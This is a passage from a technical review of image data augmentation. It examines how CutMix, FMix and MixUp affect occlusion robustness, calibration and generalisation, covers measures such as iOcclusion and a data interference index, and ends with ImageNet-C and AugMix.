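| CutMix | 80.16 | 72.92 | 55.95 | 39.69 | 7.24 |

The CutMix network leads the one trained without mixing by 4.70 points on uncovered images and by 4.98 points with half of the image covered, so nearly all of its advantage at 50% coverage is higher clean accuracy. The lead narrows to 4.30 points at 80% coverage and widens to 5.61 at 90%, the only level where CutMix clearly adds anything specific to occlusion. MixUp, which hides nothing, loses slightly less accuracy than CutMix up to 50% coverage and then falls behind even the network trained without mixing. Perhaps little could be gained at moderate levels, because the network without mixing keeps 90% of its accuracy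 with half of the image covered.

On CIFAR-100, the masking methods do much better. When the covered share of the image rises from 0% to 50%, a tiny transformer trained without mixing loses 15.3 points of accuracy and one trained with MixUp loses 19.5, while those trained with CutMix and FMix each lose about 9.4. At 80%, accuracy is 13.3% without mixing, 35.8% with CutMix and 42.1% with FMix. A second, larger transformer also loses less with CutMix and FMix than without mixing, but the difference is smaller.

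One CIFAR-100 result suggests that the test measures more than the effect of missing evidence. It comes from MergeMix, Jin and colleagues' own method, which is not a hand-crafted augmentation because it uses a model's attention to choose which regions to paste. Without the compression step they recommend at test time, the larger transformer trained with MergeMix scored 81.3% on whole images, 51.7% with half of each image covered, and 64.8% with 80% covered. Covering more of an image can't add evidence about what it shows, so unless the figures are a fluke, something else about the half-covered images must have caused errors.

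### When a box looks like a truck

Marcu and Prügel-Bennett suspected that the edges of the covering rectangle can themselves cause errors. They imagine two networks that tell cats from trucks. The first recognises cats only by their pointed ears and the second by the whole animal. If a large rectangle covers the ears, the first network fails because the only feature it uses is hidden. The second can still use the rest of the cat, but it may also fail because the rectangle adds long horizontal and vertical edges, which are typical of trucks. If it does, both networks have the same accuracy on the covered images, even though only the first depended on what the rectangle hid.

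If added edges cause errors, the extra errors should pile up in one class. For each class, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett counted how often a network wrongly chose it on altered images, subtracted the count for the original images, and kept only the increases. Write $a_{r,c}$ for the increase for class $c$ in training run $r$, scaled by the number of classes, and let $t$ be the class with the largest average increase over five runs. The data interference index is

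$$\text{DI} = \mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\frac{a_{r,t}}{\sum_c a_{r,c}}\right] \cdot \mathbb{E}_r\big[a_{r,t}\big].$$

The first factor is the share of the extra errors that fall in the class $t$. For example, it is 0.6 if $t$ is "truck" and 60 of 100 extra errors fall in that class. The second factor is the size of the increase in that class, so a few errors concentrated in one class do not produce a high score. Because $t$ is the same for all runs, a high score also requires the extra errors to fall in the same class across runs. No threshold separates high from low, and the index is useful only for comparisons. For scale, mild random noise gave an index of 0.09 on CIFAR-10 for a network trained without mixing.

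Large black boxes gave the same kind of network an index of 1.25. On CIFAR-10, the favoured class was "truck", both for images with pasted patches and for images cut into shuffled tiles. When Marcu and Prügel-Bennett deleted the truck class and retrained, the extra errors on images with pasted patches shifted to "ship". On ImageNet, shuffled tiles were often classified as "envelope".

Training with masks did not reliably remove the problem. When the test boxes were black, FMix had an index of 0.11 and MixUp 0.47, but CutMix had the highest at 2.20, with a wide spread between runs. CutMix networks train on images with pasted rectangles, but those rectangles contain pieces of photographs and are never flat black. When the test boxes held pieces of CIFAR-100 images instead, the CutMix index dropped to 0.08. The CutMix networks had apparently learned to cope with rectangles that look like the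 ones they trained on, much as the rotated networks in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment depended on how the corners were filled.

### A measure that allows for the artefacts

A second weakness of accuracy under boxes is that it mixes robustness with the model's general quality, as the ImageNet figures above also show. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett tested the same networks on typical and unusual CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy under boxes made the networks look more robust on the typical images, although covering the images reduced accuracy at the same rate in both groups.

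Their alternative, iOcclusion, compares training images with test images. Let $A(D)$ be the accuracy on a dataset $D$, and $D^p$ the same dataset with $p$ per cent of each image's pixels removed. Then

$$\text{iOcclusion}_p = \left|\frac{A(D^p_{\text{train}}) - A(D^p_{\text{test}})}{A(D_{\text{train}}) - A(D_{\text{test}})}\right|.$$

A network usually does better on images it has trained on. The reasoning is that a robust network will still recognise those images with a third of the pixels missing, so the gap between its training and test accuracy will stay open, while a fragile network's accuracy will collapse on both sets and the gap will close. Any misleading edge created by removing pixels appears in both sets, so its effect should partly cancel. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett used a method that estimates which regions matter most to the network, then removed either the most or the least important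 ones, with equal probability. In one set of CIFAR-10 runs, removing 30% of the pixels shrank the gap of the network trained without mixing from 5.47 to 1.06 points, for a score of 0.19. The FMix network's gap grew from 4.58 to 7.32 points, for a score of 1.60.

To see whether the two measures can disagree, they built a network that should be used to missing pixels but still sensitive to edges. It trained on FMix-style mixtures, but with only three masks, which the program drew at the start and reused throughout. The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with patterned patches over 30% of the image:

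| Training | Interference index | Accuracy (%) | iOcclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixing | 1.67 | 47.97 | 0.21 ± 0.10 |
| MixUp | 0.98 | 58.65 | 0.57 ± 0.18 |
| CutMix | 0.14 | 76.56 | 1.09 ± 0.17 |
| FMix | 0.15 | 78.00 | 1.46 ± 0.07 |
| Three fixed masks | 0.39 | 60.79 | 1.20 ± 0.23 |

The fixed-mask network's accuracy is close to MixUp's and 16 points below CutMix's. It ranks slightly above CutMix on iOcclusion, though the difference is within the error margins. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett conclude that accuracy is an unfair measure here because the network's sensitivity to edges lowers it. That may be right, but the argument assumes that the network is robust, which is the point in question. A network trained with only three masks may well have learned to handle little else, in which case its low accuracy is the better guide to its robustness. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett acknowledge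 that it is difficult to check whether a measure such as iOcclusion is correct without an agreed baseline.

The iOcclusion formula can also give a higher score to the worse network. Two networks could both score 100% on training images and 95% on test images. With part of each image covered, the first might score 90% on training images and 88% on test images, and the second 90% and 80%. The first is the better one to use, but its iOcclusion is 2/5 = 0.4 and the second's is 10/5 = 2. Lower accuracy on covered test images raises the score if accuracy on covered training images stays the same. So a high score can mean that the network recognises training images from the parts left visible.

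Marcu and Prügel-Bennett trained networks on CIFAR-10 with randomly assigned labels, which the networks could only memorise. Such networks do no better than chance on test images, covered or not. Yet with half of each image covered, an FMix network trained this way had more than three times the iOcclusion of a similar network trained without mixing, and more than half that of an FMix network trained on the correct labels. The researchers consider this a strength of the measure because it detects real robustness on the training images, but it is a drawback for an engineer who needs right answers on new images.

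The score is also unstable when the gap between training and test accuracy is tiny, because it divides by that gap and small fluctuations then change it a lot. Where the likely obstructions are known, as in a factory or a clinic, Marcu and Prügel-Bennett themselves say that testing with those objects could be safer.

Both measures rank CutMix and FMix well above training without mixing on CIFAR-10. The network trained without mixing scores only about 5.5 points lower on whole test images than on its training images, so higher clean accuracy can't explain FMix's 30-point lead under patches. But the patches in this test came from other photographs, as they do in CutMix and FMix training, so premise 4 was unusually easy to satisfy. The black boxes are a less favourable case for CutMix, and real obstructions such as branches and hands differ from both the patches and the boxes.

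### How hiding patches can raise clean accuracy

DeVries and Taylor attributed Cutout's accuracy gains to the network learning to use more of the image, since it can't rely on a few key features that a box may hide. Their first version of Cutout recorded which regions of an image produced the network's strongest responses, often a head or a wheel, and covered those regions the next time. Boxes at random positions worked just as well. This casts some doubt on their explanation, because one would expect targeted boxes to work better if the benefit came mainly from hiding key features.

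In *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, Oh and Yun (2024) prove that a different mechanism is possible. In their simplified model, an image is a row of patches and belongs to one of two classes. One patch contains a feature that reveals the class, as a cat's face or tail would. Each class has common, rare and extremely rare features, but each image contains only one. Another patch contains strong random noise, and the rest contain weaker noise. A network can fit a training image by learning its feature or by memorising its noise, but only learning the feature helps it classify new images.

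The outcome depends on whether the network learns the feature or the noise faster. Early in training, its response to a feature grows in proportion to the number of training images that contain it. Its response to a noise patch grows in proportion to the square of the noise's strength, since each patch occurs in only one image. Oh and Yun choose the frequencies and strengths so that the network learns common features fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, weak noise, and extremely rare features.

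Without augmentation, the network learns the common features and then fits all other images by memorising their strong noise. The loss is then too small to change the network much, so it never learns the rarer features and guesses on new images that contain them. Cutout sometimes hides the strong noise and leaves the feature visible. If an image has eight patches and Cutout hides two at random, this happens in 2/8 × 6/7, or about 21%, of the copies. The network learns a rare feature from these copies because it learns the feature faster than the weak noise that remains. It still doesn't learn extremely rare features, because there are too many weak noise patches for Cutout to hide them all.

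CutMix removes even this limit. It labels a mixed image by the share of patches from each class, so an image with three patches from a cat and five from a dog is labelled 3/8 cat and 5/8 dog. The network's output matches these labels best when every patch contributes equally. Oh and Yun prove that at the lowest possible loss, all patches of the training images in a class contribute the same amount, whether they contain a common feature, an extremely rare one or noise. The network therefore learns every feature but also memorises all the noise. If 80% of images have common features, 15% rare and 5% extremely rare, the theorems imply test accuracies of about 90% without augmentation, 97.5% with Cutout and nearly 100% with CutMix.

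These results concern clean accuracy, and the same model shows why they don't imply robustness to occlusion. Oh and Yun prove that the Cutout network correctly classifies every altered training image, including copies in which the box hides the feature and the network can only be relying on memorised noise. For those copies, premise 2 holds, at least for the predicted class, but premise 3 fails. If a box hides the feature of a new image, nothing informative remains, and the network can do no better than chance. Real photographs usually show several features at once, so real networks may be able to use those that remain visible, a possibility this model leaves out.

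The proofs cover a two-layer network with only two neurons, and far fewer training images than each patch has dimensions. Simulations with three patches, 300 images and settings outside the proofs' assumptions gave the same ordering of the three methods. In these simulations, the benefit of CutMix for extremely rare features arose late in training. In a similar model of MixUp that Zou and colleagues analysed in 2023, the benefit comes early. Oh and Yun take this difference as a sign that the two methods help for different reasons.

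## MixUp: training on blends of two images

MixUp blends two whole images, whereas CutMix takes each pixel from one image or the other. A MixUp image looks like a double exposure, with a faint dog over a cat, for example. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *mixup* because large networks can memorise their training data, and their predictions can change abruptly on inputs just outside it.

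### The algorithm

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from the distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$, whose shape depends on a setting $\alpha$.
2. Pair each image $x_i$ in the batch with a random partner $x_j$ of any class.
3. Blend the two images pixel by pixel, and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

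4. Compute the loss on the blends and update the network.

With $\alpha = 1$, all weights are equally likely. With $\alpha = 0.2$, one image makes up more than 90% of the blend in about two thirds of cases. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, MixUp approaches ordinary training, and for very large $\alpha$ every blend is close to an even average. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped, while large values made the network underfit. Blending three or more images did not help further.

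MixUp lowered the CIFAR-10 test error of a ResNet-18 from 5.6% to 4.2%, and its CIFAR-100 error from 25.6% to 21.1%. On ImageNet, the gain was larger with longer training. MixUp lowered a ResNet-50's error from 23.5% to 23.3% with 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and from 23.6% to 22.1% with 200.

MixUp also protects against wrong labels in the training set, a different kind of robustness from the four defined earlier. With half of the CIFAR-10 training labels replaced by random ones, an ordinary network memorised nearly all the wrong labels and ended with a test error of 44.6%. A network trained using MixUp with $\alpha = 32$ memorised few of them and ended with an error of 12.7%.

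### One blend at weight 0.7

Suppose the program draws $\lambda = 0.7$ for a cat and a dog. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 50 in the dog picture gets the value 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 50 = 155. The label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, and the cross-entropy loss is

$$-0.7 \log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3 \log p_{\text{dog}}.$$

| Prediction (cat, dog) | Loss |
|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.61 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 |
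| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the prediction equals the label. A network that assigns almost all the probability to the cat, the dominant image, has twice the loss of one that splits it equally between the two classes.

### Linearity instead of invariance

Over all weights, the loss is lowest when the output moves from one label to the other in proportion to the blend:

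$$f(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j) = \lambda f(x_i) + (1-\lambda) f(x_j).$$

If the network were invariant to a faint overlay, its output on the blend would equal $f(x_i)$ whatever the dog's share. This conflicts with MixUp's target, because a network that ignored the dog would output 1.0 cat on every blend and incur a large loss. "Invariance" is therefore the wrong name for MixUp's target, unless some further argument shows that the target implies an invariance.

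*InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) alters patches of an image with a generative model, mixes them back into the same image, and keeps the original label. The paper's analysis of the loss shows that, because the label stays the same, the method trains the model to be invariant to the edit.

In MixUp itself, pairs from the same class might supply the argument. A blend of two cats still has the label 1.0 cat, so for these pairs the target is a constant output. But only one pair in ten on CIFAR-10 is of this kind, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that blending within classes doesn't produce MixUp's gains. They compared several variants on CIFAR-10 at two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The table gives the lowest error for each:

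| Training | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.18 |
| Blends within one class | 5.23 |
| Blends across classes, labelled with the dominant image's class | 5.17 |
| Unblended images, slightly softened labels | 5.02 |
| Blends across classes, slightly softened labels | 4.98 |
| MixUp | 4.24 |

Most of the gain appears only when the labels are blended in the same proportions as the images. This fits the linearity explanation, although experiments that blend in images from an unrelated dataset count against it.

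A weaker form of invariance does follow from the linear target. "Cat" remains the most probable class as long as the cat has more than half the weight, although the confidence falls as that weight shrinks. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this. If a point lies only on lines between one class and others, and always nearer to that class, the best possible MixUp classifier assigns it to that class. The guarantee covers only points on such lines, and most disturbances move an image in other directions.

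Exact linearity is also impossible on many datasets. Chidambaram and colleagues give an example with four points in a plane, where one class is at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the other is at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An even blend of the two points in either class is the origin, labeled with that class. The best output at the origin is therefore one half for each class, which matches neither blend's label. In general, the best output at a point is the average label of all the blends that produce that point.

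How close trained networks come to linearity is less clear. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested networks on blends of CIFAR-10 training images and counted an error whenever the answer was neither of the two blended classes. MixUp reduced these errors, but a network that switched abruptly from cat to dog at the halfway point would also make none. *Position* (2026), a paper on how machine-learning research should test its ideas, still lists MixUp's linearity as a heuristic and proposes plotting the raw scores against $\lambda$. Plotting probabilities would be better, since the target makes those linear. The difference between the cat and dog scores should be $\log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, which is 0 at an even blend, 0.85 at 0.7, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99, so its curve gets steeper near the ends.

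### A penalty on slopes

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, connect MixUp to adversarial robustness. They begin by removing the soft labels. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, a blend labelled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog has the same average loss as one labelled "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. After regrouping the terms, each training image keeps its own label $y_i$ and moves part of the way towards a random training image $r$:

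$$x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha+1, \alpha).$$

The argument for invariance is still missing for MixUp, even though its loss now looks like the augmented loss for rotations, where the label never changes. Premise 1 fails because the same blend also occurs with the label "dog", so the best output is still 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

The next step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss at the moved image by its value and derivatives at the original one. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be the network's raw score and $p_i$ the probability it implies for image $x_i$. To second order in the step $1-\lambda$,

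$$L_{\text{mix}} \approx L_{\text{ordinary}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3,$$

$$R_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(\bar{x} - x_i),$$

$$R_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(r - x_i))^2\big].$$

Here $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, and $\bar{x}$ is the average training image. $R_2$ penalises steep slopes in the directions of other training images, most strongly where the network is unsure. The remaining term, $R_3$, depends on the curvature of $f$ and is zero almost everywhere for ReLU networks, a common type whose output is made of linear pieces.

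The link to attacks comes mainly from $R_1$. Take a linear score $f(x) = \theta \cdot x$, centre the data so that $\bar{x} = 0$, and suppose that the model classifies every training image correctly. Each image then contributes $\mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\,|p_i - y_i|\,|\theta\cdot x_i|$ to the sum. An attacker who moves the image a distance $\eta$ in the worst direction raises the loss by about $\eta\,|p_i - y_i|\,\lVert\theta\rVert$. The two amounts are equal when

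$$\eta = \mathbb{E}[1-\lambda]\;\lVert x_i\rVert\;|\cos(\theta, x_i)|.$$

Zhang, Deng and colleagues handle the second-order terms similarly, replacing $\lVert x_i\rVert$ with a lower bound on the size of the images. They prove that the approximate MixUp loss is at least as large as the approximate loss under an attack of that size, so a low MixUp loss guarantees a low adversarial loss. The result extends to ReLU networks whose score doubles when the input doubles.

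The bound covers larger attacks when the gradient lines up more closely with the image, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. In a test with 100 random points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine for a small network rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training, and several points ended above 0.8. With $\alpha = 1$, the average step is a third, so for the worst of these points the bound covers attacks of only about 2% of the point's length.

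The bound also calls for caution because it compares two approximations and applies only to training images. The MixUp loss never reaches zero, so the limit it sets on the adversarial loss doesn't either. A step of one third is also large for a Taylor expansion, though Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the approximate loss followed the true one closely for two small models on a toy dataset. They expect MixUp to protect mainly against small, single-step attacks. This agrees with the 2017 experiments, in which MixUp helped against one-step attacks but hardly at all against attacks that took repeated steps using the network's own gradients.

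The same expansion bounds how far the loss on new data can exceed the training loss. For a family of linear models that includes logistic regression, the penalty is $\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. It restricts how much the scores vary over the dataset, so the bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the data vary rather than the number of pixels. If CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, varied in only 50 directions, this factor in the bound would be about eight times smaller than under an ordinary penalty on $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. However, the penalty's strength is proportional to the average of $(1-\lambda)^2/\lambda^2$, which is finite only for $\alpha$ above 1. The usual settings for clean accuracy are 1 or below, so the formula doesn't directly apply to them.

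### Shrinkage and correlated noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, rewrite the loss differently. They treat the heavier image of each pair as the main one, with a weight $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1 whose average is $\bar\theta$. Every MixUp example is then a shrunken training example,

$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar\theta\,(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar\theta\,(y_i - \bar{y}),$$

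plus random noise that averages zero. With $\alpha = 1$, $\bar\theta$ is 0.75, so each image moves a quarter of the way towards the average image. With ten equally common classes, the label moves from 1 to 0.775 for the correct class and from 0 to 0.025 for each of the others. This softening of labels is a known technique called label smoothing, which tends to make predictions less confident.

The noise is unusual because it affects the image and the label together. If the random part of the blend makes the image more dog-like, it also adds dog to the label. Carratino and colleagues show what this does to the network's slopes. With squared error, the main penalty is

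$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \big\lVert \nabla f(\tilde{x}_i) - J_i \big\rVert^2,$$

where the size is measured relative to the covariance of the image noise, and $J_i$ is the slope of a linear regression of the label noise on the image noise. If the noise affected only the image, $J_i$ would be zero. The penalty would then favour a flat function, one that is locally invariant to the noise. Under MixUp $J_i$ is generally not zero, so the penalty favours an output that changes at a particular rate. The difference between training for invariance and training for linearity is therefore visible in the formula.

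This analysis also rests on a second-order approximation. To test the approximation, Carratino and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, leaving out the curvature term because it made training unstable. The network's training and test results closely followed those of real MixUp.

Their account also has a practical consequence. If the network has learned from shrunken images and labels, it should receive shrunken images at test time, and its output should be stretched back:

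$$\text{prediction}(x) = \bar{y}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\bar\theta}\Big) + \frac{1}{\bar\theta}\,f\big(\bar\theta x + (1-\bar\theta)\bar{x}\big).$$

On ImageNet with $\alpha = 0.5$, this raised accuracy from 77.66% to 77.80%. The same change made ordinarily trained networks worse, which supports the explanation.

### When linearity changes the model

A linear function already changes linearly between examples, so training it with MixUp should make no difference. Carratino and colleagues prove this for linear least-squares regression, where the best solution is the same with or without MixUp. MixUp does change the solution when there is a penalty on the size of the weights. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) shows that MixUp examples then have the same effect as shrinking the training data relative to the penalty.

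Chidambaram and colleagues show that MixUp and ordinary training usually find the same decision boundary for linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy, if the data are random and have far more dimensions than examples. With 100 examples, the proof applies only above about 4,700 dimensions.

In other cases, MixUp and ordinary training reach different solutions, even in very small models. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with inputs at −1 and 1, where a quarter of the labels at −1 and three quarters of the labels at 1 are positive. Ordinary logistic regression fits both shares exactly. At 0.5, its S-shaped curve gives a probability of 0.634, but the straight line between the two shares gives 0.625. The blends follow the line, so MixUp produces a gentler slope that no longer fits the original shares. In a second example, ordinary training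 finds the curve $y = x^2$. An even blend of the points (0, 0) and (2, 4) is (1, 2), which lies above the curve, so MixUp pulls the solution away from it.

MixUp can also make a decision boundary less straight. Chidambaram and colleagues trained small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The ordinary network drew a nearly straight boundary that separated them mostly by horizontal position. The MixUp network's boundary followed the crescents, because the best boundary between two classes tends to cross the lines joining their points about halfway along.

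### Rare features

The slope penalties don't explain which parts of an image a network learns to use. Zou and colleagues studied this in 2023 with a model similar to Oh and Yun's, in which a network learns only the common features under ordinary training. They prove that with MixUp it can also learn the rare features, when images containing them are blended with images containing common ones, and that most of this benefit arises early in training.

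A network that has learned more features has more left to use when a disturbance removes one. This could make it robust without any invariance to blending. But the theorem concerns clean accuracy in a two-layer network on artificial data, and nobody can count the rare features in a photograph to check whether the same thing happens with real images.

### Blends that land on another class

Premise 1 is questionable for MixUp because nobody knows the right label for a blend of two images. The label is clearly wrong when the blend resembles a third class. For example, a handwritten 3 laid over a 6 can look like an 8, but its label is half 3 and half 6. In 2019 Guo and colleagues called this manifold intrusion, because the blend enters the region of another class.

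Chidambaram and colleagues built the simplest dataset on which such a conflict makes MixUp fail. Three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with class A at both ends and class B in the middle. If $\alpha$ is very large, nearly all blends are close to equal. Of the nine equally likely ordered pairs, two combine the opposite ends and land on the middle point with the label A, while only one, the middle point paired with itself, lands there with the label B. A network that can't change its output abruptly should therefore give A a probability of 2/3 at the middle point, which belongs to B.

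The experiment was consistent with this. A small network trained with $\alpha = 128$ assigned A a probability of 0.650 at the middle point, and one trained with $\alpha = 32$ assigned it 0.603. With $\alpha = 1$, the blends spread out along the line, and the network classified the middle point correctly, assigning A a probability of 0.156. Other arrangements of points on a line cause failures even with $\alpha = 1$.

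On real images such failures seem to be rare. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that MixUp fits the original data if no training point lies on a line between a point of another class and any other point. They then trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 1024$, so that almost every training input was an even average of two images. Accuracy on the original training images stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training, even though MixUp training includes on average only one unblended image per epoch. They also prove a result that helps explain this: the midpoints of six or more randomly drawn points almost always contain enough information to recover the points.

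They also measured the distance from each blend to the nearest image of a third class, using a fifth of each dataset. No blend came close enough to conflict with a training or test image, which they take as evidence against Guo and colleagues' suggestion that conflicts explain why accuracy drops at high $\alpha$. But the measurement only rules out near-collisions in pixel values. A blend could still look like an 8 to a person or a network while being far from every 8 in the dataset.

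### Harm from long training

In ordinary training, the loss can fall to zero once the network gives every training image its correct label with certainty. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out that the MixUp loss has a minimum above zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the lowest possible loss on a blend of two classes averages 0.5. Nine in ten CIFAR-10 pairs combine two classes, so the overall minimum is 0.45. A network whose loss has levelled off at 0.6 could still fit the blends more closely, but that may not be desirable.

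*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) reports that, on several standard datasets, a MixUp network's performance on new images begins to decline after very many epochs. The reported explanation is that blended labels are partly wrong and act as noise, so the network first learns the features that are labeled correctly and later fits the errors. Zou and colleagues' finding that the benefit comes early is consistent with this, and both suggest switching to unblended images or stopping before the end of the planned training.

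At ordinary training lengths, training longer with MixUp more often helps than harms. In the 2017 ImageNet experiments, the ResNet-50 benefited from extending training to 200 epochs only if it used MixUp. *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a small vision transformer trained with both MixUp and CutMix rose from 76.20% after 110 epochs to 79.73% after 320. On ImageNet, any harm therefore starts after more epochs than most engineers use.

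### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. Underconfidence increases the error as much as overconfidence does.

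Thulasidasan and colleagues reported in 2019 that MixUp improves calibration, and the shrinkage account offers a reason. Networks are often overconfident, and softened labels reduce their confidence. The same account implies that MixUp can reduce confidence too far. The results of Bassam and colleagues on ImageNet, averaged over three runs, show higher accuracy together with much worse calibration:

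| Vision transformer | Accuracy without augmentation (%) | Accuracy with MixUp (%) | Calibration error without augmentation (points) | Calibration error with MixUp (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Wee | 75.10 | 76.22 | 3.62 | 8.69 |
| ViT-Little | 76.05 | 78.64 | 4.53 | 7.54 |
| ViT-Medium | 76.59 | 79.80 | 4.29 | 7.92 |
| ViT-Betwixt | 77.18 | 80.84 | 4.42 | 7.70 |

MixUp was not clearly the best choice for accuracy either. Augmentation that alters one image at a time was more accurate on the two smaller networks and equally accurate on the third, and it had lower calibration error on all four.

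Calibration also depends on how strongly the images are blended. On ImageNet, Carratino and colleagues measured a calibration error of 2.4 points with $\alpha = 0.25$ and 7.1 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Their test-time correction, which makes predictions more confident, reduced the error to 2.8 for $\alpha = 0.5$ but raised it to 2.9 for $\alpha = 0.25$. On corrupted ImageNet images, it raised the error for $\alpha = 0.5$ from 7.9 to 11.0. Networks tend to be overconfident on degraded images, so the lower confidence that MixUp produces is probably useful there, and the correction removes it.

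Bassam and colleagues also trained on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have over a thousand images and others only a handful. On this dataset, the smallest network had a calibration error of 0.6 points with MixUp and CutMix combined, compared with 28.5 with a method that tiles four images and also uses soft labels. So MixUp may improve or worsen calibration depending on how confident the network would otherwise be, and an engineer who relies on the probabilities has to measure calibration on the images the system will be used on.

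### Keeping the ordinary loss

Several of these problems arise because MixUp replaces the original images almost entirely. RegMixup, which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the ordinary loss and adds the mixed one to it:

$$\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \eta\,\ell(f(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the second term. The network now has a direct reason to be confident on unblended images, while the blends still shape its output between them. The price is that each step has to process both the original images and the blends.

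The three-point dataset shows how this can help. With very large $\alpha$, MixUp alone gives the middle point a weight of 2/9 for label A and 1/9 for label B. Setting $\eta = 1$ adds 3/9 to B from the ordinary loss. The best probability for A then drops from 2/3 to (2/9)/(6/9) = 1/3, so the network classifies the point correctly. The conflict is weaker but remains, because the network still gives A a third of the probability.

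Pinto and colleagues reported that RegMixup improved both accuracy and robustness to data unlike the training set. Bassam and colleagues did not include RegMixup among their thirteen baselines, so their comparison does not show whether it avoids the calibration errors they found for MixUp.

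## Image corruptions and natural shifts: the gains and how far they carry

Premise 4 is that the disturbances in a model's training resemble those in use. Nobody can predict everything that will degrade a picture. Fog, glare, a dirty lens and motion blur may all affect a car's camera on the same day. The standard test of corruption robustness therefore uses disturbances that the networks have not trained on, yet augmentation can still improve the scores by a wide margin. Either resemblance matters less than premise 4 suggests, or some of the training images resemble the test images even so.

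### ImageNet-C and its error measure

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs that degrade ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in poor light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete units; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
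- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital effects: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, which gives 75 degraded versions of every photograph. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the smaller CIFAR datasets.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the error measure divides by the errors of a fixed reference network, AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

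$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition. A relative version subtracts the network's clean error from every $E_{s,c}$ and AlexNet's clean error from every term in the denominator, so it measures only the error that the corruptions add.

Corruption error and relative corruption error can disagree. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, and a newer network misclassifies 24% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%. Its relative corruption error is 36/36, or 100%, because fog adds 36 points to both networks' error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error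 (mCE) fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE did not improve.

Hendrycks and Dietterich, who created the ImageNet-C benchmark, discourage training on its test corruptions, though they allow other distortions, because a network can adapt to a known corruption without becoming robust in general. In 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues had already found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare networks for other kinds.

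### AugMix and related methods

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, tried to avoid this narrow adaptation by making the training images as varied as possible. Their program alters an image as follows:

1. Pick one to three operations at random from a list that includes rotation, sideways shifts and posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels). Apply them in sequence, each at a random strength.
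2. Do this three times, always starting from the original image.
3. Blend the three results with random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to 1.
4. Blend the outcome with the original, using another random weight $m$:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

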